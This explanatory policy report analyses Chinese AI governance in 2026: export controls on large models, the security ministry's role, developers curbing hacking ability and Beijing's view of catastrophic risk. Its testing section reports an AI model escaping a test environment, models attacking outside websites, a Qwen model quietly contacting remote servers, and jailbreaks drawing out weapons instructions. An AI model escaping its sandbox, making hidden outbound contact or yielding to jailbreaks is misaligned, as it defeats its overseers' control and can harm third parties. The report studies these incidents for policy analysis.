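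### How companies could avoid the tests

The size threshold is the easiest to avoid, because a developer chooses the number of parameters when it designs a model. ChinaTalk expects that some laboratories could keep their models just under 2 trillion parameters. A model with 1.95 trillion might perform almost as well as one with 2.05 trillion, and its developer could train it for longer to make up the difference. The extra training would not cross the compute threshold, because the model would start far below it.

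The ranking test could catch such a model, but a developer also has some control over the model's ranking. It could export the weights before submitting the model to any evaluation, or publish only the model's weaker test results. It has less control once customers start using the model, because platforms publish usage figures and outsiders run their own tests. Because the ranking test is vague, it is harder both to avoid and to comply with honestly.

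ChinaTalk points out that companies have an incentive to release models above the thresholds before the catalogue becomes final, because weights published by then would be exempt. If many did, announcing the controls would speed up the spread of the technology they were meant to restrict, at least for a few months.

Know-how could also leave China through hosted services. A foreign laboratory could send a restricted Chinese model millions of questions and train its own model on the answers, a form of distillation that Anthropic says Chinese developers used on Claude. No weights would cross the border, so MOFCOM's exemption for online services would cover the access. Moonshot could forbid this in its terms of service, but such terms have not protected Anthropic very well.

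### What the controls are for

MOFCOM's public explanation is mostly about misuse. Its spokesperson said malicious-code technology could fall into the hands of "non-state actors or malicious entities" and threaten critical infrastructure, and that the controls would help keep AI under human control. This explains the cyber entries well and also fits a biomedical entry that would ban exports of technology for making certain pathogens more dangerous. The announcement came while China and the United States were discussing how to notify each other of AI incidents, so Beijing had a reason to show that it took such dangers seriously.

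Misuse is a weaker explanation for the rules on large models. A model's size and popularity are poor indicators of whether it would help someone attack a hospital. MOFCOM would exempt hosted access, which criminals could use as easily as banks can, and would make it easy to release open weights, which nobody can take back once they are published. None of the tests covers whether a model obeys a shutdown command, so the large-model entry has little to do with the promise of human control. The 12 solar technologies on the same list are not an AI danger, though MOFCOM justifies controlling them by their use in defence and space.

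Protecting intellectual property explains those rules better. A competitor would want weights, source code and training methods, while hosted access reveals much less about how a model works. Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, said in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) that the catalogue could prevent others from "cherry-picking" advanced technologies. A company that publishes its weights gives away part of its property, but it usually keeps its training data and training code, and the draft would protect the code. ChinaTalk adds that Xi does not separate this aim from national security. In 2020 he told a Politburo study session that protecting intellectual property was a matter of national security.

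Other observers think Beijing wants something to bargain with. ChinaTalk describes the catalogue as a "toolbox of weaponizable dependencies", because recent additions have included technologies for rare earths and batteries, where China dominates world production. The United Daily News headline *陸收緊AI大模型技術出口 反擊美國封鎖人工智慧晶片* (2026) presents the October draft as a counter-attack against American chip restrictions. Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura told Bloomberg that Beijing was signalling that it would not stand still just because relations with the West had steadied. MOFCOM denies targeting any country and calls the revision routine, although a new registration system took effect the same day.

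China's leverage also depends on what other countries need from it. A country that can't replace Chinese rare earths has to negotiate for them, but one that has downloaded Kimi K3 already has the model. American laboratories have stronger models of their own, so China could put more pressure on countries that rely on its cheap open-weight models and want the next version. MOFCOM has also promised these countries easier technology exports for cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China is setting up. In a news report carried by KSAT, Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia suggests that the draft could be a defensive response to Western countries' own sovereignty requirements for AI and other key technologies.

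The list has 23 entries and could reflect more than one of these motives, though protecting intellectual property seems the strongest for the large-model rules. MOFCOM's use of its discretion would help to distinguish them. If it quickly granted licences for Kimi K3's successor, that would be evidence against the bargaining explanation, while an unexplained delay during a trade dispute would support it.

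## How much the security agencies shape AI policy

The Ministry of State Security (MSS) had been warning about AI all year, but two economic and scientific ministries issued the October export controls. Greitens notes that outside observers have often treated the MSS's social-media posts as a key sign of how far Beijing will tighten control. Reading the posts this way makes sense only if the MSS has real influence over policy.

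### Three accounts of the ministry's role

The MSS might write or block policy, set the agenda by raising problems that other ministries then turn into rules, or mainly publicise decisions that the Party leadership and other ministries have already made.

Each account predicts different evidence. A ministry that wrote AI policy would sign the main rules. One that blocked policy would leave traces, such as a plan that stalled after it objected. One that set the agenda would usually speak before other bodies, which would then adopt its wording or specific proposals. One that only publicized policy would speak after others had acted and propose little of its own.

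More than one account of the influence of the Ministry of State Security (MSS) could be true, since it might have a veto over what power companies buy but no say over chatbots. Whatever else it does in private, publicity is certainly part of its work. In May 2023 Xi told the Central National Security Commission that public education about national security was important, and the commission approved a document on it. The MSS opened its WeChat account two months later. Its public warnings therefore carry out an instruction from above.

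### Who signed the main rules

| Document | Status | Issuing bodies | Police (MPS) | MSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign investment security review, December 2020 | Binding | NDRC, MOFCOM | No | No |
| Cybersecurity review measures, December 2021 | Binding | CAC and 12 others | Yes | Yes |
| Generative AI measures, July 2023 | Binding | CAC and six others | Yes | No |
| "AI + Manufacturing" opinions, January 2026 | Guidance | MIIT and seven others | No | No |
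| Agent guidelines, May 2026 | Guidance | CAC, NDRC, MIIT | No | No |
| Announcement 48, October 2026 | Draft catalogue, binding registration | MOFCOM, MOST | No | No |

Of these documents, the MSS signed only the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Cybersecurity Reviews* (2021). The measures apply when operators of critical infrastructure buy network products and services, or online platforms process data, in ways that could affect national security. For example, if a power company wanted to buy a coding agent for its grid software, the purchase might need a review in which the MSS had a say. An office within the CAC organises these reviews, so the MSS does not run even this process.

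The Ministry of State Security (MSS) was not among the six bodies that agreed to the Cyberspace Administration of China's (CAC) *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), the main binding rules for chatbots. Those six included the education ministry, the broadcasting regulator and the police. The CAC's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) confirms that the MSS was also absent from the agent guidelines.

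The security agencies' role in reviewing foreign takeovers is less certain. The review system that reversed Meta's purchase of Manus has its office in the NDRC, and its rules put the NDRC and MOFCOM in charge. The rules do not list the other members, so the MSS may advise on particular deals.

Signatures are good evidence of formal responsibility but weaker evidence of influence. Ministries can comment on each other's drafts without signing them, and nobody outside the government sees those comments. Chen Yixin, the minister, also has a personal connection to Xi. He was a senior aide to Xi in Zhejiang province between 2002 and 2007, and later helped run the office of Xi's leading group on reform. Greitens adds that several officials with state security backgrounds have risen to senior leadership posts.

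Even so, the signatures are evidence against the idea that the MSS writes most AI policy. The ministry was willing to sign a rule publicly in 2021, but it did not sign the later ones. Its clearest formal power is over what sensitive organisations buy, while other agencies regulate what AI developers build and sell.

### Warnings and what followed them

Several actions by other ministries came soon after MSS statements, but an earlier event could explain each action equally well.

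| MSS statement | Later action by others | Earlier event |
|---|---|---|
| 15 April 2026: Chen calls for better security reviews | Later in April: reviewers block the Manus deal | Meta had agreed the purchase in December 2025, and a review was under way |
| 15 April: Chen calls for better export controls | October: Announcement 48 | MOFCOM had controlled some AI exports since 2020 |
| 8 June: warning about relay services | 8 July: the NVDB's warning about Claude Code | A Reddit user exposed the hidden check on 30 June |
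| 13 September: Chen's article on six dangers | 14 September: TC260's third safety framework | TC260 had published a version each September since 2024 |
| 13 September: Chen calls for faster AI laws | 3 November: an NDRC official promises a comprehensive law | The State Council had promised faster legislation in May |

A sequence like this would be weak evidence of MSS influence even without the earlier events. The MSS has warned about AI every year since 2023, so almost any new rule will have followed one of its warnings. Drafting also takes months, and a ministry may have begun work on a rule long before the warning. The warning and the rule may both be responses to the same event, such as a speech by Xi or the release of a powerful new American model. It is also possible to underestimate the MSS's influence, because it could have persuaded another ministry in private and published its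 own warning only afterwards.

The MSS sometimes acted after another agency had. The CAC began its campaign against unregistered AI services on 30 April 2026, more than five weeks before the MSS warned about relays, and the MSS mentioned the campaign in its notice.

The best evidence that the security agencies set the agenda is the part of Announcement 48 on cyber tools. In September Chen warned that AI could find software flaws in bulk and write malicious code, and a month later MOFCOM proposed export controls on AI that does either. But MOFCOM had been discussing export controls with companies since July, and its proposal would stop Chinese tools from going abroad, whereas Chen feared that foreigners would use their own models against China. MOFCOM also told reporters that industry regulators, research institutes and industry bodies were among those involved in preparing the draft, but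 it did not mention any security agency.

Better evidence would be an official citing an MSS assessment as the reason for a rule, or a leaked draft with the ministry's corrections. Neither has come to light for any of the AI rules above. The public record so far fits publicity better than agenda-setting, but agenda-setting is harder to rule out because it can happen entirely in private.

### Chen's article in *Qiushi*

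The MSS also has its own reasons to want more AI. On 15 April 2026, China's annual National Security Education Day, Chen published an article in *Qiushi*, the Party's main theory journal, where he usually writes a commentary for the occasion. Chen (2026) set out six "struggles" for the years to 2030, against subversion, hegemonism, separatism, terrorism, espionage and blockades.

Chen placed AI mainly within the struggle against blockades, by which he meant foreign restrictions on technology. In the full Chinese text, he called for China to "comprehensively advance" AI research, industry and use. He wanted the country to concentrate on the "chokehold" technologies that it cannot beg, buy or otherwise obtain from others. He also called for special protection of China's most important technical assets and early warning of foreign attempts to steal them.

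Chen places his call for better export controls and security reviews under the struggle against espionage. This suggests that the MSS sees outflows of technology partly as theft to prevent, whereas MOFCOM manages them through licences. He did not say which technologies to control or how.

Chen gave much less space to the dangers of AI itself than he had in his September article. He called for assessing and preventing the potential risks of frontier technology but did not mention loss of control. He wrote more about applying AI to the ministry's own work, and wanted it to drive the next stage of the ministry's networks and data systems.

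Trivium China's *China's spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026) highlights another passage, in which Chen wanted national security work to move from reacting to events towards "proactive shaping". Trivium China reads this as a sign that Beijing intends to keep building leverage over other countries. The shift could also justify a larger role for the MSS, since shaping events takes more staff and money than reacting to them.

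Chen had already called for greater technological self-reliance in his 2024 article for the tenth anniversary of Xi's security doctrine, published in English as *Fully Implement the Overall National Security Outlook*. In January 2026, Xi told the Politburo to take "extraordinary measures" on core technologies and to solve the chokehold problems as quickly as possible. Three months later, Chen was applying that instruction to his own ministry, as one would expect of an official who carries out decisions made above him.

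### The operation to obtain chips

The MSS may be trying to get around those chokeholds. *China's spies set sights on AI semiconductors years before Nvidia scandal*, a New York Times investigation by Buckley and Barnes published in late November 2026, reports that the ministry has run a covert campaign for at least two years to obtain the advanced chips needed for AI. Chen created a team that leads the effort and reports directly to him. The team helps Chinese companies acquire chips and smuggle them into China, and it gathers intelligence on the semiconductor industry and its suppliers.

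The claims about the team come from several serving and former security and intelligence officials in Asia, the United States and Europe, who all spoke anonymously. They all work or worked for governments outside China, some of which restrict chip sales to China and would benefit from publicity about smuggling. That is a reason for caution, but officials from several countries gave the account. Chen's own writings confirm that he considers the struggle against blockades one of his ministry's main duties, but not that the team exists or that any smuggling took place.

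Buckley and Barnes also report that American officials accuse Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman, of working with the MSS to spy on the chief executive of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. China has called the espionage claims "pure fabrication", and Huang has not responded to requests for comment. China's denial concerns her case and does not directly address the account of Chen's team. It is unclear what role, if any, she had in the chip campaign. Huang founded Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and rented computing capacity to Chinese businesses. The American government is investigating whether Megaspeed smuggled chips into China.

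An earlier New York Times report, published on 20 November, covered possible military links. It traced about $3.6 billion in Chinese government funding through companies associated with Huang's family or business associates, according to DNA India's *Did China's spy agency run a 2-year campaign to smuggle Nvidia chips?*. The money supported technology projects, including data centres that received Nvidia chips, but the newspaper did not establish that the Chinese military had used the data centres' computing power. This report and the one about Chen's team rest on different evidence, so support for one does not confirm the other.

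If the account of the team is right, the MSS promotes Chinese AI as well as guarding against the dangers of AI. More computing power would let Chinese developers train larger models, which would also bring any danger of losing control of them closer. The MSS has no obvious reason to see a contradiction here, because the dangers it describes come mostly from China's enemies, and more capable domestic models would help against them.

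The chip campaign does not show that the ministry sets AI policy. Buckley and Barnes report that the Central Science and Technology Commission, a secretive Party body that Xi created in 2023, coordinates the wider effort to overcome foreign restrictions. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang leads the commission, which ranks above the ministries. On this account, the MSS supplies intelligence and covert help for a policy that others direct. Alex Joske, who studies the Chinese security services at the consultancy Garnaut Global, thinks Chen is also signalling to the Party leadership that he has made competition in AI a long-term priority. If so, Chen is probably seeking influence as well as exercising it.

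The MSS was already a customer for AI. The Boston Globe's *Chinese spy agency rising to challenge the CIA* (2023), another New York Times investigation, quotes internal memos about meetings during the pandemic between MSS officers and Chinese contractors. The officers complained that the cameras in Beijing's embassy district were inadequate. They asked for an AI program that would combine camera footage with car registrations, phone data and lists of contacts to instantly produce a file on each person of interest. American officials and a person with knowledge of the deal said the ministry got the program.

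### The ministry's think tank

The MSS can also try to influence policy through research. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank affiliated with the ministry, houses the country's main research institute on Xi's security doctrine. Chen called for world-class think tanks on national security in his *Qiushi* article, so he appears to want more of this work.

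In late November 2026 CICIR's president, Fu Xiaoqiang, published a front-page article in Study Times, the newspaper of the Central Party School, which trains senior officials. *Segurança Nacional* (2026), a Portuguese-language report by Hoje Macau, summarises the article. Fu argued that institutions lag behind technology, which lets risks build up in unregulated areas. He wanted faster legislation on AI, data security and biotechnology.

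Fu also proposed a national risk-detection network that would use AI to combine information from different government bodies and industries. It would monitor threats in technology, computing, finance and biology in real time. Fu wrote that a cyberattack or a false news story can set off a chain reaction much larger than the original incident, because economic, financial and information systems depend on one another. An early warning might allow officials to stop it before it spread.

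Fu was supporting an existing policy when he called for faster AI laws. The State Council had promised the same thing more than six months earlier, and the NDRC official had repeated the promise about three weeks before Fu's call. His network goes further than the legislative plan, but it closely resembles the AI supervision platform that Chen had proposed in September. Xi had also asked for AI monitoring and early warning in April 2025.

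The network would be a better test of agenda-setting than the call for new laws, because it is a specific proposal. If another ministry built something like it and gave the MSS access to the data, that would be reasonable evidence of influence. Fu's article is weak evidence of what the MSS intends. A think tank affiliated with a ministry can propose ideas that the ministry has not adopted, and much of the article covers familiar subjects such as deepfakes and dependence on foreign technology.

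### The police and the military

The Ministry of Public Security (MPS) has a larger formal role in AI regulation than the MSS. It signed the generative AI measures and the cybersecurity review measures. Its Cybersecurity Protection Bureau also runs the graded protection system, which requires companies to secure their networks according to how much harm a breach would do. A company that installs an AI agent on an important network therefore has to satisfy the police as well as the CAC.

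Asia Society finds that the MPS is paying more attention to weaknesses in AI systems and the risks of deploying them. Its authority overlaps with the CAC's. The MPS was missing from the agent guidelines, even though an agent with access to a company's network is an obvious concern for network police. This is possibly because the guidelines mainly promote and standardise agents, which leaves less for the police to enforce.

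The Chinese military passes assessments to the leadership through its own channel. Asia Society describes groups under a science and technology commission of the Central Military Commission (CMC), the Party body that commands the armed forces. The military set them up in 2018 to find commercial breakthroughs and bring them to military users, and they have been active in Chongqing, Xi'an and Shenzhen. Open records suggest they have kept working despite recent purges. The military can use the groups to report on frontier AI without going through the CAC or the MSS, although no public source shows what they have reported.

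The military's formal part in the October 2026 export controls was small. The CMC's Equipment Development Department joined MOFCOM and the customs administration in issuing controls on drones, according to Akin, but it did not sign Announcement 48. This is slightly surprising because MOFCOM and MOST proposed to ban exports of high-performance agents for defence. The law may explain the difference, since the drone controls fall under the regime for dual-use goods and the technology catalogue does not. The missing signature is therefore weak evidence that the armed forces had no opinion on the AI entries.

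### The pull of the growth ministries

The strongest evidence against the security agencies having a veto over AI policy is how quickly the government is spreading AI. In August 2025 the State Council launched its AI Plus plan to bring AI into industry, services and government. The government's guidelines on AI agents are partly meant to carry out that plan, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). They cover 19 uses of agents, which a University of Hong Kong summary says include energy, public transport, the courts, e-government and banking. A leak or a hostile takeover in any of these areas would be the kind of harm the MSS warns about. If the MSS could block policy and wanted to slow the spread of agents, these uses would have been an obvious place to start.

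MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026) applies the same policy to factories. MIIT issued it with seven other bodies, including the NDRC, MOFCOM and the agency that supervises the central government's state-owned companies. The CAC is the only one of the eight whose main job is regulating the internet, and neither the police nor the MSS is among them.

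On 21 April 2026 the State Council published opinions on the services sector that called for faster development and adoption of "smart programming tools" and supported their procurement. Trivium China reads this as a nudge to state-owned companies to adopt AI agents. On the same day, the MSS issued its second warning about data poisoning, which explained how someone might corrupt an AI model.

The manager could follow both by buying a Chinese coding agent and asking the supplier how it checks its training data. The MSS warned about a risk of using AI but did not tell companies to stop using it. Xi's doctrine also encourages officials to treat growth and security as parts of one task. According to China Policy's *Beijing's national security strategy during the 15th 5-year plan*, earlier governments considered security a precondition for development, while under Xi each is supposed to produce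 the other. The two sides therefore rarely have to contradict each other in public, so it is hard to find a clear case in which either won.

Incentives still favour adoption. The Chongqing city government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026) sets a target of more than 90% uptake for new AI devices, agents and similar applications by 2030, and aims for the city's core AI industry to exceed 250 billion yuan (about $35 billion). Its safety goal for 2030 is a governance system that is "basically" complete. Local officials can easily show progress towards the numerical targets, but nobody can say exactly when a safety system is basically complete, so missing that goal is less likely to hurt anyone's career.

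The NDRC may be the most influential ministry in AI policy because it signed the generative AI measures and the agent guidelines, houses the office that reviews foreign takeovers, and oversees the National Data Administration. Asia Society reports that the NDRC also hosts the office of a leading group on semiconductors, which includes an organisation specifically for AI. Asia Society does not find that the NDRC specialises in the safety of frontier models.

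### Who can test a model and who can act

Asia Society describes an expertise-authority gap between the institutes that can test AI and the bodies that can act on it. Neither the security agencies nor the growth ministries have closed this gap. Asia Society argues that Xi has made it harder to close by dividing AI among several senior leaders since the 2022 Party congress, so that no single official controls the whole field.

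Some of the technical expertise is in research institutes. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier AI risks. Zeng Yi leads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which the Chinese Academy of Sciences set up in February 2025. Both institutes can study dangerous AI capabilities but cannot order a company to delay a release.

If the Shanghai laboratory found that a new Chinese open-weight model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, it could warn the developer or publish the result. The CAC could use its registration system to keep the model out of public chatbots in China, but that system does not cover releasing weights for download. The MSS investigates espionage, which does not include a careless release. MOFCOM's draft controls would make new open-weight releases easy to approve, and none of the thresholds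 for large models is based on biological danger. Several agencies could probably stop the release if the leadership told them to, but none is routinely responsible for deciding whether to allow it.

American government testers cannot stop a release either, but the Center for AI Standards and Innovation has voluntary agreements to test models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. Asia Society sees more cooperation between the centre and developers than between Chinese testers and developers. American nuclear laboratories have also tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting since April 2024. Asia Society finds no comparable ties in China between the institutes that test models and the police or security bodies that could arrange classified tests.

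Cybersecurity is a partial exception, because the MSS and the MPS have strong expertise in it. Their staff may well be able to judge whether a model can break into a network. No public source suggests that either ministry has comparable skill in biology or in testing whether a model resists human control. This may be one reason the MSS writes far more about cyberattacks and leaks than about those other dangers.

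The MSS could also have more influence than its signatures suggest, because the research institutes lack the security services' direct access to the leadership and could not easily correct a threat assessment. If an assessment exaggerated one danger or left out another, Xi might not hear from anyone who had tested the model. No such assessment has become public, so this is only a possibility.

Chen's supervision platform and Fu's detection network would collect more information about AI risks, but neither would necessarily test models before release. Asia Society expects the AI dialogue with the United States to do more to close that gap, because Beijing would need technical counterparts for the American testers. It thinks this could lead Beijing to concentrate testing in a few members of the China AI Safety and Development Association and give them more power. It suggests watching whether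 the Chinese delegation includes Zeng as a sign of how Beijing will approach the talks.

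## How far official concern has changed what developers do

By autumn 2026, Chinese officials had spent three years warning about AI, mostly in speeches and non-binding guidance. Several leading developers then began to limit how well their models could hack. These limits are the best evidence so far that official concern has changed what developers do, though the companies also had their own reasons for adopting them.

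### Models with weaker hacking skills

Bloomberg reporters Ding and Anderson wrote on 17 November that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot had released models with reduced offensive cyber abilities and better defensive ones. Alibaba had also withheld the weights of its newest flagship Qwen model, so outsiders could not download and customise the full version.

| Developer | Model | What it did | When it released the model |
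|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3 | Reviewed security and told organisations about flaws in their systems, then published the weights | August |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Removed cyber-related training data, then published the weights | Late October; weights on 5 November |
| Tencent | Hy4 | Reduced cyber functions before release | Early November |
| Alibaba | Latest flagship Qwen | Reduced offensive abilities and withheld the weights | By mid-November |

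A developer keeps the most control by withholding a model's weights, because it can watch how customers use the model and close their accounts. A developer that publishes the weights can't do much after release, so it has to remove dangerous abilities beforehand. Hackers like open-weight models because they can run them on their own computers and change the settings. In October the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries.

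Moonshot has given the most detail about how it tried to do this. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company removed cyber-related material from the training text and from the reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises and is scored. It kept the material on general coding. Moonshot then tested whether the model, K3.1 Pro, could find and exploit software flaws in a controlled environment. It scored 81.0%, against 90.5% for a similar version without the safety measures. Nobody has independently verified these results.

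If the score is the share of tasks completed, filtering the data doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%. But the model's predecessor had scored only 33 on the same benchmark, as an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute points out (Colville, in *Closing in on Mythos 5*). The new model therefore improved by 48 points with the filtering and might have improved by 57.5 without it, so the filtering removed about a sixth of the potential gain.

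Moonshot says that better general coding data also made the model better at hacking. This is plausible, because repairing a program takes much the same understanding as breaking into it. That overlap also means a developer can't filter out all the hacking skill without damaging the coding skill that customers want. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that filtering balanced cost and effectiveness well but that no method eliminates the risk.

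Artificial Analysis, an independent evaluator, gave Moonshot's K3.1 Pro the highest cybersecurity score of any open-weight model and found that it refused no questions on safety grounds, whereas Alibaba's Qwen refused some. On one important benchmark, K3.1 Pro scored within three percentage points of Anthropic's Mythos 5. Moonshot published the weights anyway, arguing that defenders should not have to depend on a few proprietary systems, though attackers can download the model too.

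Moonshot also said it aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". American companies currently set that frontier with closed models, so each time those models improve, Moonshot could release something more dangerous and still meet its aim.

Moonshot's comparison also shows that the company trained a version with stronger hacking skills. It did not release this version, so China's generative AI rules don't cover it. Moonshot has not said publicly what it did with the version.

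### Did the government cause the changes?

Ding and Anderson connect the new models to the Ministry of Commerce's October draft, which would ban exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. The draft gave developers a good reason to reduce the hacking ability of their general coding models, because officials could classify such a model as a banned tool and are less likely to do so if it is worse at hacking.

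However, the draft came too late to explain everything. Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro about a week after the ministry published the draft. Training data has to be filtered before training, so for a model with about 3 trillion parameters, Moonshot must have decided to filter it well before the announcement. Z.ai's security review took place two months before the draft.

Both companies may have expected the rules. The ministry had been discussing export controls with developers since July, and Z.ai was among those it consulted. Both had also seen American agents break into real systems that summer. Colville adds that a September report by Z.ai and the consultancy Concordia AI suggested filtering dangerous training data. By then, developers and safety researchers were discussing the idea as well as officials.

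Commercial motives explain Alibaba's decision to withhold its weights better than the draft does. People who can't download a model have to pay for access, which is how Anthropic and OpenAI make money. The ministry had promised automatic licences for new open-weight releases, so the large-model rules alone gave Alibaba little reason to stop publishing. The draft's ban on attack tools might have given it one, if Alibaba thought Qwen was close to the limit.

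Reports of hackers using DeepSeek's model also make Chinese models harder to sell to foreign banks and governments. Charles Li of TeamT5, which tracks cyber activity in the Asia-Pacific region, told Ding and Anderson that Beijing wants to balance international sales with strategic control. He thinks Beijing increasingly treats cyber capabilities as strategic assets. A government with that view would want to keep the best hacking models in China, but would not necessarily want developers to stop making them.

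The models that companies sell in China offer a partial test of whether export rules caused these changes. The rules would not apply to Chinese customers, so a developer that cared only about them could sell a stronger version at home. Moonshot instead filtered the data for the model it released to everyone, which looks more like a decision about safety or reputation. Tencent and Alibaba have published too little for the same comparison. On the available evidence, the government probably strengthened and sped up changes that some companies had other reasons to make.

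The reported changes also deal only with cyberattacks, although Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in Hong Kong in November that models would soon be able to do biological harm too. A DeepSeek researcher told a panel at the World Internet Conference that month that the company was still exploring limits on some capabilities, according to Colville.

### What tests have found

In August, the American cybersecurity company Frontier Security found that Kimi K3 had broken out of a testing environment from the UK's AI Security Institute. Bloomberg reported the finding in The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026). Unlike American models in some of the summer's incidents, K3 did not go on to attack other companies' websites. The researchers concluded that K3 lacked sufficient cyber controls.

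The test doesn't show how often K3 would do this, or that Chinese models are more likely to do it than American ones. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had been involved in similar breaches. Moonshot filtered hacking material for K3.1 Pro, but filtering doesn't directly teach a model to stay within the limits of its task. A model that is worse at hacking will escape less often only if escaping takes hacking skill.

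Cohere Labs, a Canadian-founded research group, found that a smaller Alibaba model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, occasionally tried to contact Alibaba servers. In fewer than one in 100,000 tasks, it tried to upload a short line of text to a server in Beijing, although the researchers were running it offline. It also tried to download files from a server in Singapore without being asked. Other security companies reproduced the behaviour. One of them, Zenity Labs, found no trigger phrase that would suggest a deliberate backdoor and suspected an accident in training. Colville reports that all the companies thought an accident more likely, though none ruled out a backdoor. If it was an accident, Alibaba released the model without noticing behaviour its developers had not intended.

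Chinese institutes have also tested models for dangerous abilities. The industry ministry's think tank, CAICT, measured how easily users could get attack code out of Chinese coding models. PACEbench, a benchmark by the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, tests models in conditions closer to a real attack. The researchers put a model in a network of several machines without telling it which were vulnerable, rather than giving it one isolated flaw. The model had to chain flaws together and get past real defences such as web application firewalls, which filter out suspicious traffic.

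According to AI Safety in China, the researchers tested seven frontier models. Some succeeded on simple tasks with a single flaw, but their performance fell sharply on larger networks and none got past the firewalls. The researchers concluded in late 2025 that the models did not yet pose a significant real-world threat, but that conclusion is now out of date. The benchmark could still be useful for checking a model before release, but no Chinese rule is known to require developers to run it.

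Chinese testers have published less about biological and chemical weapons. CAICT's 58-page safety report of November 2025 did not discuss them. AI Safety in China found this surprising, because CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had publicly stressed the danger.

Foreign researchers have found weak safeguards in Chinese models. In December 2025 Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* described the China Media Project's tests of DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen-3-Max. Both models gave what the testers considered accurate instructions for making explosives, fentanyl and anthrax. The testers got around the models' refusals in about five minutes, using a kind of jailbreak prompt that people had used on ChatGPT three years earlier. In the British institute's tests of unnamed models, some took up to seven hours to jailbreak.

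DeepSeek's own technical papers reported up to three times as many successful jailbreaks of its models as of comparable ones. The company said a separate risk control system solved this, but the China Media Project ran its tests on DeepSeek's website, where that system was presumably switched on. The American government's testing centre found that agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on American models, a result cited in CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026).

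All these results are for models from 2025, and the China Media Project's test was informal. Still, the results are what one would expect if official reviews of chatbots concentrate on political content.

### Is Beijing serious about catastrophic risk?

One view is that the government is serious about AI risk but has only begun to act. A late 2025 opinion article in *Nature* argued that China leads the world in AI governance and that other countries should join its planned World AI Cooperation Organization. MIRI, an American campaign group, also sees "promising signals" from China.

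Evidence other than speeches supports this view. TC260's frameworks describe self-replication and the loss of human control in more detail than diplomacy would require. CAICT, a government think tank, published poor safety results for well-known domestic companies, although this didn't help China's image or exports. The October draft would ban exports of technology for making certain pathogens more dangerous, a measure unrelated to political control. China has also turned AI guidance into binding standards quickly before, as it did with content labelling.

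Some of the planning is quite specific. In November 2025, around 40 Chinese and foreign experts published a report through the World Internet Conference, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) organises. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge and Zeng Yi led the work. The report proposed shared early-warning systems and emergency procedures for suspending risky experiments and halting model deployment. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, the report could influence the CAC because of the agency's close ties to the conference.

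Skeptics argue that safety language mainly serves political control, industrial policy and diplomacy. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, makes the broadest version of this argument, writing that the Party treats AI systems as "instruments of political control, economic dominance, and great-power competition". The China Media Project doubts China's sincerity on narrower grounds, asking why a country so devoted to regulating AI should lag on something as basic as jailbreaks.

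The sceptics can also point to what officials leave out. Chen Yixin began his list of dangers with political security and did not mention loss of control. At the 2025 conference that published the experts' report, the official accounts of the opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and did not discuss its safety. The conference's theme a year later was open source, which Premier Li Qiang promoted in his keynote as a way for countries to share the benefits of AI. Moonshot released its model's weights no more than three days later.

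Chinese policymakers largely take a position between these two, seeing AI as "a powerful but governable technology", in the words of CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). An official who believed this would sincerely support research on loss of control and still see no reason to delay a model. CAICT's medium-low ranking for loss of control fits this view well.

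The best evidence in this dispute comes from decisions in which safety conflicts with growth or openness. Speeches and frameworks can't settle it because both sides expect them. The best recent example is Moonshot's release of K3.1 Pro, the most capable open-weight hacking model available, while the government was taking comments on rules against AI attack tools. No official is known to have objected. A government that prioritized preventing catastrophic misuse would at least have wanted to test the model before its release.

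This partly supports the sceptics. Leaders may have accepted Moonshot's argument about defenders, or no agency may have had the authority to stop the release. A lack of authority would show poor preparation, but not necessarily a lack of concern. It is also hard to see how removing hacking data from a model would help the Party control public opinion, though it was a company that chose to remove it.

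The view that Chinese officials take frontier AI risk seriously would be much more convincing if they delayed a popular Chinese model because of a dangerous-capability test, imposed a binding shutdown requirement for agents, or required companies to report incidents.

### Why Beijing rejects a slowdown

The same dispute affects how people interpret Beijing's response to American calls for slower development, such as Dario Amodei's September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". Rao (2026) reports in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* that Beijing dismissed such calls while warning that AI threatened China's stability. The Party-run Global Times brought up the "Cold War" in its criticism.

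The terms of the proposal help explain that charge. Qian, who also studied the relay market, quotes Amodei's condition that democracies should slow down only as far as their lead over authoritarian countries allows. Amodei wanted to keep that lead "as large as possible". On a trip to Washington, several people told Qian that the United States should tighten export controls and measures against distillation to gain enough of a lead to slow down. When she asked how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer.

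This is a bad offer for Beijing. If both countries slowed equally, China would stay behind. If the United States slowed only after restricting Chinese developers further, China would bear the burden of a pause without having any say in it. Falling behind is itself a security problem for Chinese officials, because Chen counts foreign monopoly among the six dangers of AI.

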